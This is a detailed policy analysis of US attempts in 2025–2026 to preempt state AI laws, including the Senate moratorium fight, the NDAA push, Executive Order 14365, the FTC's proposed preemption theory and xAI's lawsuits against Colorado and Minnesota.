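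| House-passed, May 22 | 10 years | Direct ban on enforcement | Also laws with criminal penalties |
| Cruz's first text, June 5 | 10 years | Condition on BEAD money, loosely worded | Technology-neutral laws, but no exemption for criminal laws |
| Revised text, June 26–27 | 10 years | Applies if the state takes any of the new $500 million | Technology-neutral laws |
| Cruz–Blackburn deal, June 29 | 5 years | As in the revised text | Also child safety and artists' likenesses, unless the law puts an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI |

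The parliamentarian accepted the funding condition on June 21, which surprised its opponents. Jason Van Beek, who lobbied against it for the Future of Life Institute after two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete that he had never seen such a ruling. She reopened the question five days later because the wording might have let the Commerce Department take back BEAD money from states that wanted none of the new $500 million. Under the revised text, only states that accepted a share of the new money would risk losing BEAD funds, but they would still risk their entire allocation.

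Cruz's solution put the most pressure on rural states, many of them governed by Republicans, even though Republicans defended the clause as a restraint on California and New York. Montana and New York were due to receive similar amounts from BEAD, but the money equaled 22 percent of Montana's state budget and 0.3 percent of New York's, so New York could have refused it far more easily.

According to Axios (2025), advocacy groups quickly warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion, and linking the moratorium to broadband "backfired". The warning was fair for Cruz's first text but more debatable after the revision, because a state could then keep its AI laws by turning down its share of the $500 million, an average of $10 million per state. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*,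 Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that states would not have a free choice because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could make them accept the deal or lose all their broadband funds.

### Letters, petitions and state officials

The groups began to organize within days of the clause's publication. On May 19 Demand Progress, a technology advocacy group, sent House leaders a letter with about 140 signatories, including ARI, Encode, Public Citizen, the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Musicians, Actors' Equity and Greenpeace. NCLC's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025) reproduces the text, in which the signatories acknowledge that they will "undoubtedly disagree" about other parts of the bill. They mention cyberattacks and biological weapons once, at the end of a list of harms that begins with rents.

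Two days later Common Sense Media, Encode, the child-advocacy group Fairplay and the Young People's Alliance released a letter from 77 organizations, this one mostly about children. Common Sense Media (2025) quotes its complaint that AI companies would get "no rules, no accountability, and total control", and the letter's examples include sexualized AI companions and social media algorithms. The House passed the clause the next day, which left little time for either letter to influence the vote.

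The groups then turned to the Senate. ARI, Accountable Tech and Public Citizen started a petition that drew over 25,000 signatures in its first two weeks, according to MacKenzie's *Coalition Petition Effort Opposes State AI Law Preemption*. By June 17, Common Sense Media and Consumer Reports had joined and the total had passed 60,000, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* (2025). That averages about 1,200 signatures per state, too few on their own to worry most senators.

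Common Sense Media also publicized a poll it had run with Echelon Insights. More than four in five voters, and over three-quarters of Republicans, agreed that AI is exciting but risky and that America "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade". The statement was worded in a way that is hard to disagree with, and the question offered no argument about China or compliance costs, so the result is little evidence of what voters would think after hearing both sides.

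State officials probably had more influence with Republican senators than the nonprofits did. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the governor of Arkansas and a former Trump press secretary, led a letter from 17 Republican governors. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes it along with letters from 40 attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. The attorneys general wrote that the moratorium would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws from legislatures of both parties. These officials had their own reason to object, because the moratorium would have taken power away from them, so the nonprofits cannot simply credit their campaign for the letters.

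### Different arguments for different senators

The Republican senators who opposed Cruz did so for different reasons. A political consultant who advised groups on the other side told Obsolete that Republican lawmakers fell into two camps: those who disliked special treatment for Big Tech, such as Josh Hawley of Missouri, and those who cared about states' rights.

Texas, where Governor Greg Abbott had just signed a broad AI law, shows how the states' rights argument worked. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that Senator John Cornyn was concerned about the moratorium's effect on the law. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator, wrote to Cornyn and Cruz to ask them to remove the clause. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the Texas legislature had finished its session and could do nothing about the loss for two years. ARI lobbied members of Congress on states' rights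 and consumer protection. Steinhauser, who had once run Cornyn's campaign, described the states as laboratories where lawmakers could test rules before Congress adopted them.

Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the most prominent Republican opponent, was concerned about children and musicians. She had long worked on children's online safety, and her state had passed the ELVIS Act to protect musicians. On June 18 she appeared at a briefing against the clause with Cantwell and the attorneys general of Tennessee and Washington, one from each party (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025). Parents whose children had died after online harm, including Megan Garcia of Florida, also wrote to lawmakers. Garcia has sued a chatbot company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son.

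Conservative organizations opposed the moratorium out of concern for child safety and distrust of the tech industry. The Institute for Family Studies objected that it would override laws in "blue and red states" against AI-generated pornography, including images of children, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. The Heritage Foundation wrote that it would block state efforts against Big Tech's abuses without any federal safeguards. Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban on State* (2025) explains that many on the right were still angry at social media companies for removing posts during the COVID-19 pandemic and around elections, and saw no reason to trust the same firms with AI.

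Hardly anyone in this campaign argued mainly about catastrophic risk, although groups founded to prevent it did much of the organizing. Two exceptions on the conservative side were the Alliance's paired advertisements and Greene, who wrote that she would not vote for "skynet and the rise of the machines".

### The case for one national rule

A company that puts a chatbot on the internet offers it in every state at once, so it may have to follow each state's rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI told Cruz at a hearing in May that he found it hard to imagine complying with 50 different sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI does not stop at state borders and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

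Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that supported the moratorium, wrote to Senate leaders on May 28 that more than a thousand AI bills were pending in the states. It wanted a pause to give Congress time to develop national standards. It also pointed out that states could still enforce technology-neutral laws on consumer protection and civil rights, which was important because laws against fraud would still have covered fraud committed with AI. But the group described the moratorium as a pause on new laws, when it would also have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws.

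The burden is likely to be heaviest for small firms, which cannot pay lawyers to follow every legislature. Alvarez, who opposes the moratorium, concedes that small firms' worries about cost and complexity "may not be baseless", but adds that large companies would gain at least as much from preemption.

Supporters also argued that delay would help China. The American Edge Project, a lobbying group with money from Meta, made this its main theme, and Obsolete reports that it planned to spend seven figures on cable and online ads for the moratorium. Ryan Fournier, chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that the moratorium would stop "blue states like California and New York" from handing the future to China. His complaint contains a better argument, which is about democracy. If California regulates how developers train a model, they will probably train one model to California's standard and sell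 it everywhere, so voters in Ohio will live under a rule they had no part in choosing.

A dollar figure for the benefits appeared only after the Senate vote. In November 2025 Trevor Wagener, chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that Wagener expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

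The total depends heavily on those assumptions. If state laws slow adoption only half as much as Wagener thinks, and the extra revenue shrinks in proportion, the savings fall to about $320 billion. If state laws hardly affect adoption, the savings are less than $40 billion. The estimate also covers only the federal budget, so it leaves out most of what residents lose when their state can no longer enforce a law against deepfakes or biased hiring software.

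### The groups' reply

Opponents denied that the state laws conflicted. Obsolete asked supporters of the moratorium for a case in which one state required what another prohibited. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group, answered that state bills used 57 different definitions of AI, but gave no example of a contradiction. One apparent conflict is between Colorado's AI law, which requires companies to keep hiring data, and the right to have data deleted in California, but the California law exempts data that a company must keep by law.

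This is a better answer to the claim that state laws conflict than to the claim that they are costly to comply with, because a firm still has to find out which of 57 definitions covers its product. And if firms take the usual advice and follow the strictest law everywhere, one state can end up setting the rule for all, as Fournier argues.

But the number of bills is a poor measure of the burden. CCIA's own analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131, about 12 percent. Many of those 131 would not apply to any given company.

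Opponents of the moratorium noted that China already regulates AI more strictly than the United States does. Chinese companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams that June, and Chinese developers have still narrowed the American lead. This is good evidence that regulation does not have to stop progress. It does little to answer the argument against a patchwork of state laws, because China's main rules are national.

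The groups had a stronger argument when they objected that the moratorium offered nothing in return. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wanted simpler rules but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument" because it offered no national policy as a backstop. Alvarez observed that transformer models, the type of system behind today's chatbots, did not exist ten years earlier, so legislators in 2025 could hardly know what they were agreeing to leave alone until 2035.

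Another objection was that companies facing many state laws have a reason to accept a federal one, and a long freeze would remove that reason. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance warned that the ban would give Big Tech "all the leverage to stop federal legislation". Privacy law offers some support for his view. California passed its privacy act in 2018, and Congress has still not passed a general privacy law, partly because industry opposed the bills, according to Alvarez. But Congress had never frozen state laws on AI, so nobody could show what companies would do during a freeze.

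### The last 48 hours

By the last week of June, Blackburn, Hawley, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin were the clause's most determined Republican opponents. The four of them and all 47 Democrats made 51 votes, exactly enough for an amendment to strike it.

On Sunday, June 29, Blackburn made a deal with Cruz and dropped her plan for such an amendment. Under the deal, the moratorium would last five years, and states could still enforce laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites a Politico report that she also hoped Cruz would help advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

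In *The AI Moratorium*, published at 9:55 that night, Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock (2025) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued that the new text probably failed to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. The text listed those laws, along with common law (rules that judges develop case by case), as examples of "generally applicable" laws. The list ended with a comma, followed by the condition that these laws must not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.

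The key question was whether the condition applied to the whole list or only to the last item, common law. Arnold and Bullock thought the comma pointed to the whole list. They also thought the condition made more sense for specific statutes, because common law is so general that it would rarely burden AI disproportionately. The ELVIS Act deals almost entirely with AI and its costs fall on AI companies, so a court could easily find its burden disproportionate. Companies could also sue and force the state to defend the law for years, even if it eventually won.

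Thierer's institute, R Street, took the other side. Its article *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* describes the deal as simply naming a few more kinds of exempt law, but acknowledges that critics were still debating the deal's closing words.

On Monday advocacy groups sent the legal analysis to Senate leaders. ARI said the loophole reached "even the ELVIS Act", and a coalition of more than 130 organizations wrote that laws about new harms from AI burden AI systems "by design". Songwriters of North America and the labor federation AFL-CIO also rejected the deal. Common Sense Media, whose issue the deal was meant to settle, complained that nobody had consulted it.

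A second campaign started on the right the same morning. Nguyen reconstructed it for The Verge in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*. At 8 a.m. Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who heads the Article III Project, phoned Steve Bannon and asked for the first hour of his program, *War Room*. Davis told him the deal was "actually worse than the original". They spent the day urging viewers to call their senators about what they called "AI amnesty". Bannon also phoned Blackburn, and says he told her his audience would back her if she gave up the compromise.

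Around 6 p.m. Bannon announced on air that Blackburn had withdrawn her support for the moratorium. Blackburn confirmed it two hours later, saying that the language could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". By 9 p.m. she had filed an amendment to strike the whole clause, with Cantwell as cosponsor. Nguyen then counted the Senate at 50–50, with Blackburn, Hawley and Paul joining the Democrats. A tie would have left the moratorium in the bill. Susan Collins of Maine then signed on as well.

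Cruz later said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" the night before, and lobbyists expected the president to endorse it publicly at about 1 a.m. Davis says he urged Trump's staff to keep the president out of it, and Trump issued no statement.

Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted on Blackburn's amendment to remove the clause. It had already held at least 45 votes in the session, and the amendment was the first to pass, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Cruz, seeing that he had lost, suggested adopting it by voice vote, which records no names or tally. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. The amendment passed 99–1, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the clause.

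The tally therefore shows how few Republicans wanted to go on record for a measure that was bound to fail and had angered their governors. Not all 99 senators in the majority opposed preemption, and Cruz, who voted with them, certainly supported it. The real contest was on Monday, over one or two votes.

The large margin made it much harder for John Thune, the Republican leader, to restore the moratorium through a final amendment full of party priorities, as opponents had feared he would. Of his 53 members, 52 had voted to remove it. The whole bill then passed only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, as MeriTalk reported, so Thune could not lose a vote over a side issue. Reconciliation had let Cruz try to pass a moratorium without Democrats, but it also gave every reluctant Republican unusual power.

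### How much the nonprofits mattered

Republican staffers and conservative tech lobbyists told Nguyen that the reversal was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Van Beek largely agreed, though he could have claimed some credit for his own side. But much of the detail comes from Bannon and Davis themselves, and Blackburn's office disputed that Bannon had persuaded her to leave the deal. Davis's figures are also less impressive than his claim to have "lit up" the Senate switchboards. He counted 9,000 contacts from 3,000 people, an average of 90 per senator, or about 170 if all went to Republicans.

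The nonprofits' best claim to influence is the argument about the loophole. It was public before Davis phoned Bannon, the groups took it to Senate leaders that day, and Blackburn cited the wording of the text as her reason for withdrawing. Bannon and Davis attacked the same loophole on air, calling it "semi-truck sized", though Davis is a lawyer and may have found it himself. Blackburn probably needed both a reason to think the deal had failed on its own terms and some assurance that Trump's supporters would forgive her for leaving it. The two came within hours of each other, so nobody can say how far either would have moved her alone.

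Advocates also did easily overlooked work among Democrats. Four Republicans were enough to defeat the moratorium only if no Democrat defected, and advocates told Obsolete in late June that they were working hard to secure all 47. National Democrats had not always helped them; Nancy Pelosi, for example, had opposed SB 1047 the year before. The moratorium's supporters made this work much easier by putting the clause in Trump's budget bill, which Democrats were going to oppose anyway.

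Alvarez attributes the moratorium's defeat mainly to bad drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into a reconciliation bill. Those problems explain why the clause was so vulnerable, but defeating it also required someone to read the text overnight and explain its flaws to a senator.

Transformer gives the AI safety groups "a lot of credit" for the result but doubts that it was a victory for their cause. In its view, a moratorium limited to laws on extreme risks, such as SB 1047, would probably have passed. Blackburn's conduct supports this view. She accepted a five-year freeze as long as she believed that it spared laws protecting children and musicians, although it would have covered frontier safety laws in any state that took the money. New York's legislature had passed such a law, the RAISE Act, earlier that month. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects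 of AI, similarly said of the whole coalition that it is easy to agree "on what we don't want". Representative Brett Guthrie, whose committee had written the original clause, said within days that he would seek preemption by another route.

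## The defense bill and the executive order of late 2025

Republican leaders next tried to use the annual defense authorization bill. On November 17, 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise of Louisiana told Punchbowl News, which covers Congress, that they were "still looking at trying to do that". Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against the large technology companies, reproduced the report beside its call to defeat the plan. Scalise gave up on the plan on December 2. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which moved much of the dispute to federal agencies and the courts.

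### Why Scalise chose the defense bill

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) sets policy and spending levels for the military, and Congress passes one every year. It is widely viewed as must-pass and often used to carry other measures, according to Lima-Strong (2025) in *Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium on AI Laws*. Most successful federal AI lawmaking since the release of ChatGPT has come through the NDAA, according to Kraus (2026) in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The version enacted in December 2025 ran to 1,259 pages and included a title on AI and other new technologies.

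The House and Senate had each passed a defense bill that did not preempt state AI laws, and their armed services committees were negotiating the final text. Most members can only accept or reject that text as a whole, so if negotiators had added preemption, a senator who wanted to save the state laws would have had to vote against the military's budget.

The defense bill was also exempt from the budget rules that had forced Cruz to tie his moratorium to broadband money, so the measure's sponsors could have written a plain ban on enforcing state laws. But senators can filibuster a defense bill, so the sponsors needed more votes, including at least seven from outside the party even if no Republican defected. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Commerce Committee, called the measure "a poison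 pill", meaning a clause unwelcome enough to sink the whole bill.

Trump had kept silent before the Senate vote of July 1, but on November 18 he asked for one federal standard and told Congress, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". He warned that China would otherwise catch up and that some states wanted to build diversity ideology into AI models. The White House and its allies kept pressing through the Thanksgiving recess, according to Everett (2025), *Fight over state-level AI rules heats up in Congress*.

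Nobody published the clause. MacKenzie complained in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, written for ARI, that not even an outline of its scope or length was available. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025), published after the attempt was over, still could not report what the clause would have contained. The secrecy probably hurt the measure's supporters. In June Cruz could offer Blackburn exemptions and defend their wording, but in November a Republican who worried about chatbots and children had no exemption to point to. Opponents could also describe the plan as the same moratorium again, with no published text to contradict them.

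### Letters from organizations, legislators and attorneys general

Demand Progress gathered about 140 signatures against the House clause in May and more than 250 organizations for a letter sent to Congress on November 19. Its *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025) lists Mozilla, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Friends of the Earth among them. The letter warns first about rents, then about civil rights, and last about cyberattacks and biological weapons, nearly the same order as in the spring.

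ARI released a letter from state lawmakers the following Monday. MacKenzie, in *290 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA*, counts over 290 signatories from 43 states, including 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent. Those party figures add up to 280, so the affiliation of at least ten signatories is unclear. Republicans made up more than a third of the rest. The lawmakers wrote about scams against the elderly, risks to young people online, and workers and artists. They did not ask Congress for any particular AI policy, which made it easier for both conservatives and liberals to sign.

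On November 25 the nonpartisan National Association of Attorneys General sent congressional leaders a letter signed by 36 attorneys general, from 32 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. The association calls the coalition bipartisan without giving a party count, but the signers include the attorneys general of Idaho, Mississippi, South Carolina, California, New York and Louisiana, which is Scalise's state. Those of Texas, Florida and Colorado did not sign. The administration would soon attack Colorado's AI law. Forty attorneys general had signed a letter in the spring, so official opposition was still broad but had not grown.

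These officials later took up the concerns of the AI-risk groups more directly. In September 2026, 26 attorneys general again asked Congress not to override state laws. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that they also called for mandatory safety testing, public incident reports and international coordination to prevent uncontrollable superintelligence. The November 2025 letter had dealt with deepfakes, spam calls and rent-setting software. The later coalition had ten fewer members, and the more ambitious requests may have led some attorneys general not to join.

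Most of the opposition in Congress came from people who had opposed the earlier moratorium or would have been expected to. The Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), the bloc of left-wing House Democrats, voted by a supermajority to formally oppose the clause. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, and her cosigners objected to the clause and to a leaked draft of the executive order. Republican opponents included Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas.

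On December 2, Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption but said leaders were looking at other places, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). In a fuller version of his remarks carried by PYMNTS, he explained that the defense bill needs "a separate coalition". The next day, the Office of Rep. Ross (2025) published a letter from members about state laws that protect women and girls from AI-assisted harassment. The letter opposed attaching a moratorium to the defense bill or any other unrelated bill.

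In MacKenzie's *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*, ARI credited the result to a coalition of parents, state lawmakers, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers. Scalise's own explanation points to a shortage of votes. He needed Democrats, and Republicans had already learned from the July vote that the subject divided them. There was no roll call this time, and no Republican publicly changed sides as Blackburn had, so the letters' separate effect is impossible to measure. The letters did make it hard to present preemption as a technical addition to a defense bill, the kind of measure that gets through at that stage. The White House also had less reason to keep fighting because it had an executive order ready.

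### Advertising for a national rule

The industry's side had far more money for advertising. The super PAC Leading the Future set up a nonprofit, Build American AI, to run issue ads. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the nonprofit would spend eight figures by the spring and seemed ready to target politicians who wanted state regulation. Its campaign opened on November 24, the day of the state lawmakers' letter, with a budget of $10 million, according to Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report. Nathan Leamer, the nonprofit's executive director, said there was "broad public demand" for a uniform approach.

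Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit, bought a smaller ad campaign in the last week of the push. Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation* describes its 30-second spot, "Now". The ad opens by claiming that "America is losing the AI race to China and liberal states are to blame", attacks California and Governor Newsom, quotes Trump, and tells Congress to set "one national rulebook". The group's funders include Elon Musk, whose estimate that AI might annihilate humanity the Alliance for Secure AI had used in an advertisement five months earlier.

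| | Alliance for Secure AI, June 2025 | Build American AI, from November 2025 | Building America's Future, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported size | Six figures | $10 million; eight figures planned by spring | Six figures |
| Audience | Washington area, with one spot for the right and one for the left | The public, Congress and the states | National television, and online in Washington |
| Danger | AI itself: lost jobs, human extinction | A patchwork of state laws | China and Democratic-run states |
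| Request | None in the quoted lines | A national policy that overrides state laws | One national rulebook |
| Donors | Not public | Not public | Press reports name Musk; no full list |

Unlike the Alliance, Building America's Future told viewers what Congress should do, and it appealed to only one party. Blaming liberal states might dissuade Republicans who were tempted to side with their governors, but it gave Democratic senators no reason to supply any of the seven missing votes. The Alliance's two advertisements suited a bill that needed support from both parties, although the bill under debate in the month they ran did not need it.

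Neither Build American AI nor the Alliance has to name its donors, which is why critics call Build American AI a "dark money" group. The public knows somewhat more about the industry's money, because Leading the Future must report its contributors to the FEC and nobody disputes that Build American AI is its offshoot. Leading the Future's two heads, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, nevertheless presented their opponents as the ones with something to hide, promising to expose the "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

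Advertising for the president's AI policy grew much larger in 2026. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, started a $100 million campaign for the midterms through a group called the Innovation Council, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. The campaign's themes included stopping state AI safety laws and building data centers faster.

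### Subpoenas to the nonprofits

By then, OpenAI had also subpoenaed some of the nonprofits. One evening in August 2025, a sheriff's deputy brought papers from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. *OpenAI #15*, from Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reproduces Calvin's account. *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that there were two subpoenas, one for Encode and one for Calvin personally. Calvin made the story public in October, after California's frontier transparency act, SB 53, had become law. By that month, OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to an NBC News report carried in San Francisco Foundation's *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

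The subpoenas were part of the lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI, in which Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. They were for documents about any role Musk had played in founding Encode, and for Encode's communications with him and with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Calvin answered that no such documents existed.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied publicly that Encode had become part of the case by siding with Musk early, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether Encode had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He said that having a sheriff's deputy deliver the subpoena was normal procedure and that OpenAI had not sued Encode or Calvin.

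This is a reasonable defense of the questions about Musk, since a company may fairly ask whether its opponent in court is paying an organization that files briefs for him. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* describes another request in the same papers, for all Encode's documents and communications about SB 53 and its "potential impact on OpenAI". Kwon's explanation is a poor defense of that request, because Encode's discussions with legislators and allies had no obvious bearing on Musk's suit, and OpenAI could have asked about payments from rivals if it suspected that one was directing the lobbying. Kwon also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only sent comments on harmonizing it with other standards, but according to the same article, the company had publicly fought the bill.

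Such requests burden small organizations more, whatever the motive. Encode had three employees and found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin thought had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Tyler Johnston, who heads the Midas Project, a watchdog group that follows AI companies, said in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* that insurers had refused to cover the group because of news about the subpoena. He denied taking money from Musk or speaking with him, and said the group had criticized Musk for running xAI so badly that it made OpenAI look "saintly in comparison".

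In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of stoking fear of AI to obtain rules that would hurt startups. If he was right, the nonprofits that lobbied for the same state laws were helping one company against its competitors, knowingly or not. OpenAI instead suspected that Musk and Zuckerberg were behind the groups. But all of these companies train frontier models and would have to obey the laws themselves.

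The frontier laws give Sacks limited support. Their computing threshold is far beyond what a startup normally uses, and they don't exempt Anthropic. But a large developer with a safety staff can comply more cheaply than a newcomer that has just crossed the threshold, so the rules could favor established firms even if nobody intended that. The groups' undisclosed donors make the suspicion harder for them to dispel.

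### Executive Order 14365

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, created it in a memo of January 9, 2026, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The order also directed the Commerce Department to publish a list of state laws that conflict with national AI policy and to refer the "onerous" ones to the task force.

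A state with such a law could also lose broadband money. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), issued on the day of signing, specifies the "non-deployment" part of BEAD, which is what remains of a state's share after it has paid for building networks. This threat was narrower than the one in Cruz's bill, which had put a state's whole allocation at risk. But it had a weaker basis, because the president was attaching the condition on his own after the Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a similar one, on the same program, from Cruz's bill.

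The order's exemptions limit the federal statute that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress, but they do not stop the task force from suing over a state law on an exempt subject. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary by the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation, lists child safety, data center infrastructure and the AI systems that state governments buy for themselves as subjects on which states may go further.

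An order of this kind cannot void a state law. The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, but Congress writes the statutes, and a president can only direct the officials who carry them out. Congress used the Airline Deregulation Act to stop states from regulating air fares, but the order had no such statute behind it. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a company must comply with a state AI law until Commerce refers the law, the Justice Department sues, and a judge grants an injunction. The threat to funds works faster, because a governor may choose to weaken a law rather than wait for a court to decide whether the money was ever at risk.

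Opponents replied mainly by pointing to this lack of authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the signing that the president has no power to "eliminate" state laws. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, had already argued in a published letter that its objections were the same whether preemption came in the defense bill, a separate bill or an order. Butler's point was legally sound, but it did not protect states from the cost of being sued by the federal government.

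### The FTC's theory

The order also asked the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, to explain when existing federal law overrides state AI rules. On July 1, 2026, the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments on a draft policy statement. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that the agency would apply Section 5 of the FTC Act, which forbids deceptive business practices, to companies that steer their systems' outputs toward undisclosed aims instead of what users ask for or reasonably expect.

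Suppose an employer uses an AI tool to rank job applicants, and the developer adjusted the rankings to satisfy a state anti-discrimination law without telling the employer. On the FTC's reasoning, the developer may have deceived its customer, so federal law forbids what the state law requires. In its notice, the FTC (2026) applies this reasoning to Colorado's AI Act and claims conflict preemption, calling such a law "impliedly preempted" wherever it conflicts with the federal scheme.

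But the developer in this example could probably obey both laws by telling the employer about the adjustment, and the draft provides for disclaimers. In comments to the agency, EFF (2026) and other public-interest groups objected to the disclaimers too, arguing that they would violate the First Amendment by having a federal agency decide which AI outputs are accurate. They also argued that Section 5 gives the FTC no power to displace state laws that Congress has left alone. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the document is guidance, not a rule, so a court could disregard it. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

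### Colorado and Minnesota

No court had ruled by then that federal law overrides a state AI law, on the FTC's theory or any other. The Justice Department had taken part in two cases, both brought by Musk's company xAI.

xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026 over its 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems, which was due to take effect on June 30. The department joined on April 24. According to PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026), the federal government had never before directly joined a suit against a state AI law. Its argument had little to do with a patchwork. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) explains that the department accused Colorado of violating the Equal Protection Clause by making companies discriminate by race, sex and religion. In Axios' *Justice Department joins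 xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026), assistant attorney general Harmeet Dhillon says the state was forcing companies to build "woke DEI ideology" into their products. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* observes that the department's complaint left out the law's effects on other states, and that its press statement did not mention the task force.

Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided on an injunction. The court never had to decide, because on May 14 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on notice to consumers. According to EPIC, the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". The replacement is the clearest gain the administration can claim from the order, though it came from the state legislature rather than a court. The old law's approaching start date would have put pressure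 on Colorado anyway, so the suits may have sped up a revision that was already likely.

In Minnesota, the administration criticized a state ban on AI tools that turn a real person's picture into a sexual image. The state Senate had passed the ban unanimously, and only one House member failed to support it. A company can owe up to $500,000 for a violation even if it did not know what a user was doing, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violated freedom of speech. In a statement filed on August 18, the Justice Department took no side on whether to block the law, but argued that it went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the AI industry.

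District judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that he criticized xAI for waiting almost three months and found that it had not shown a threat of irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. On October 2 the federal appeals court for the region paused enforcement while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban*, so the pause is a setback for Minnesota but doesn't show whether other states' laws are safe.

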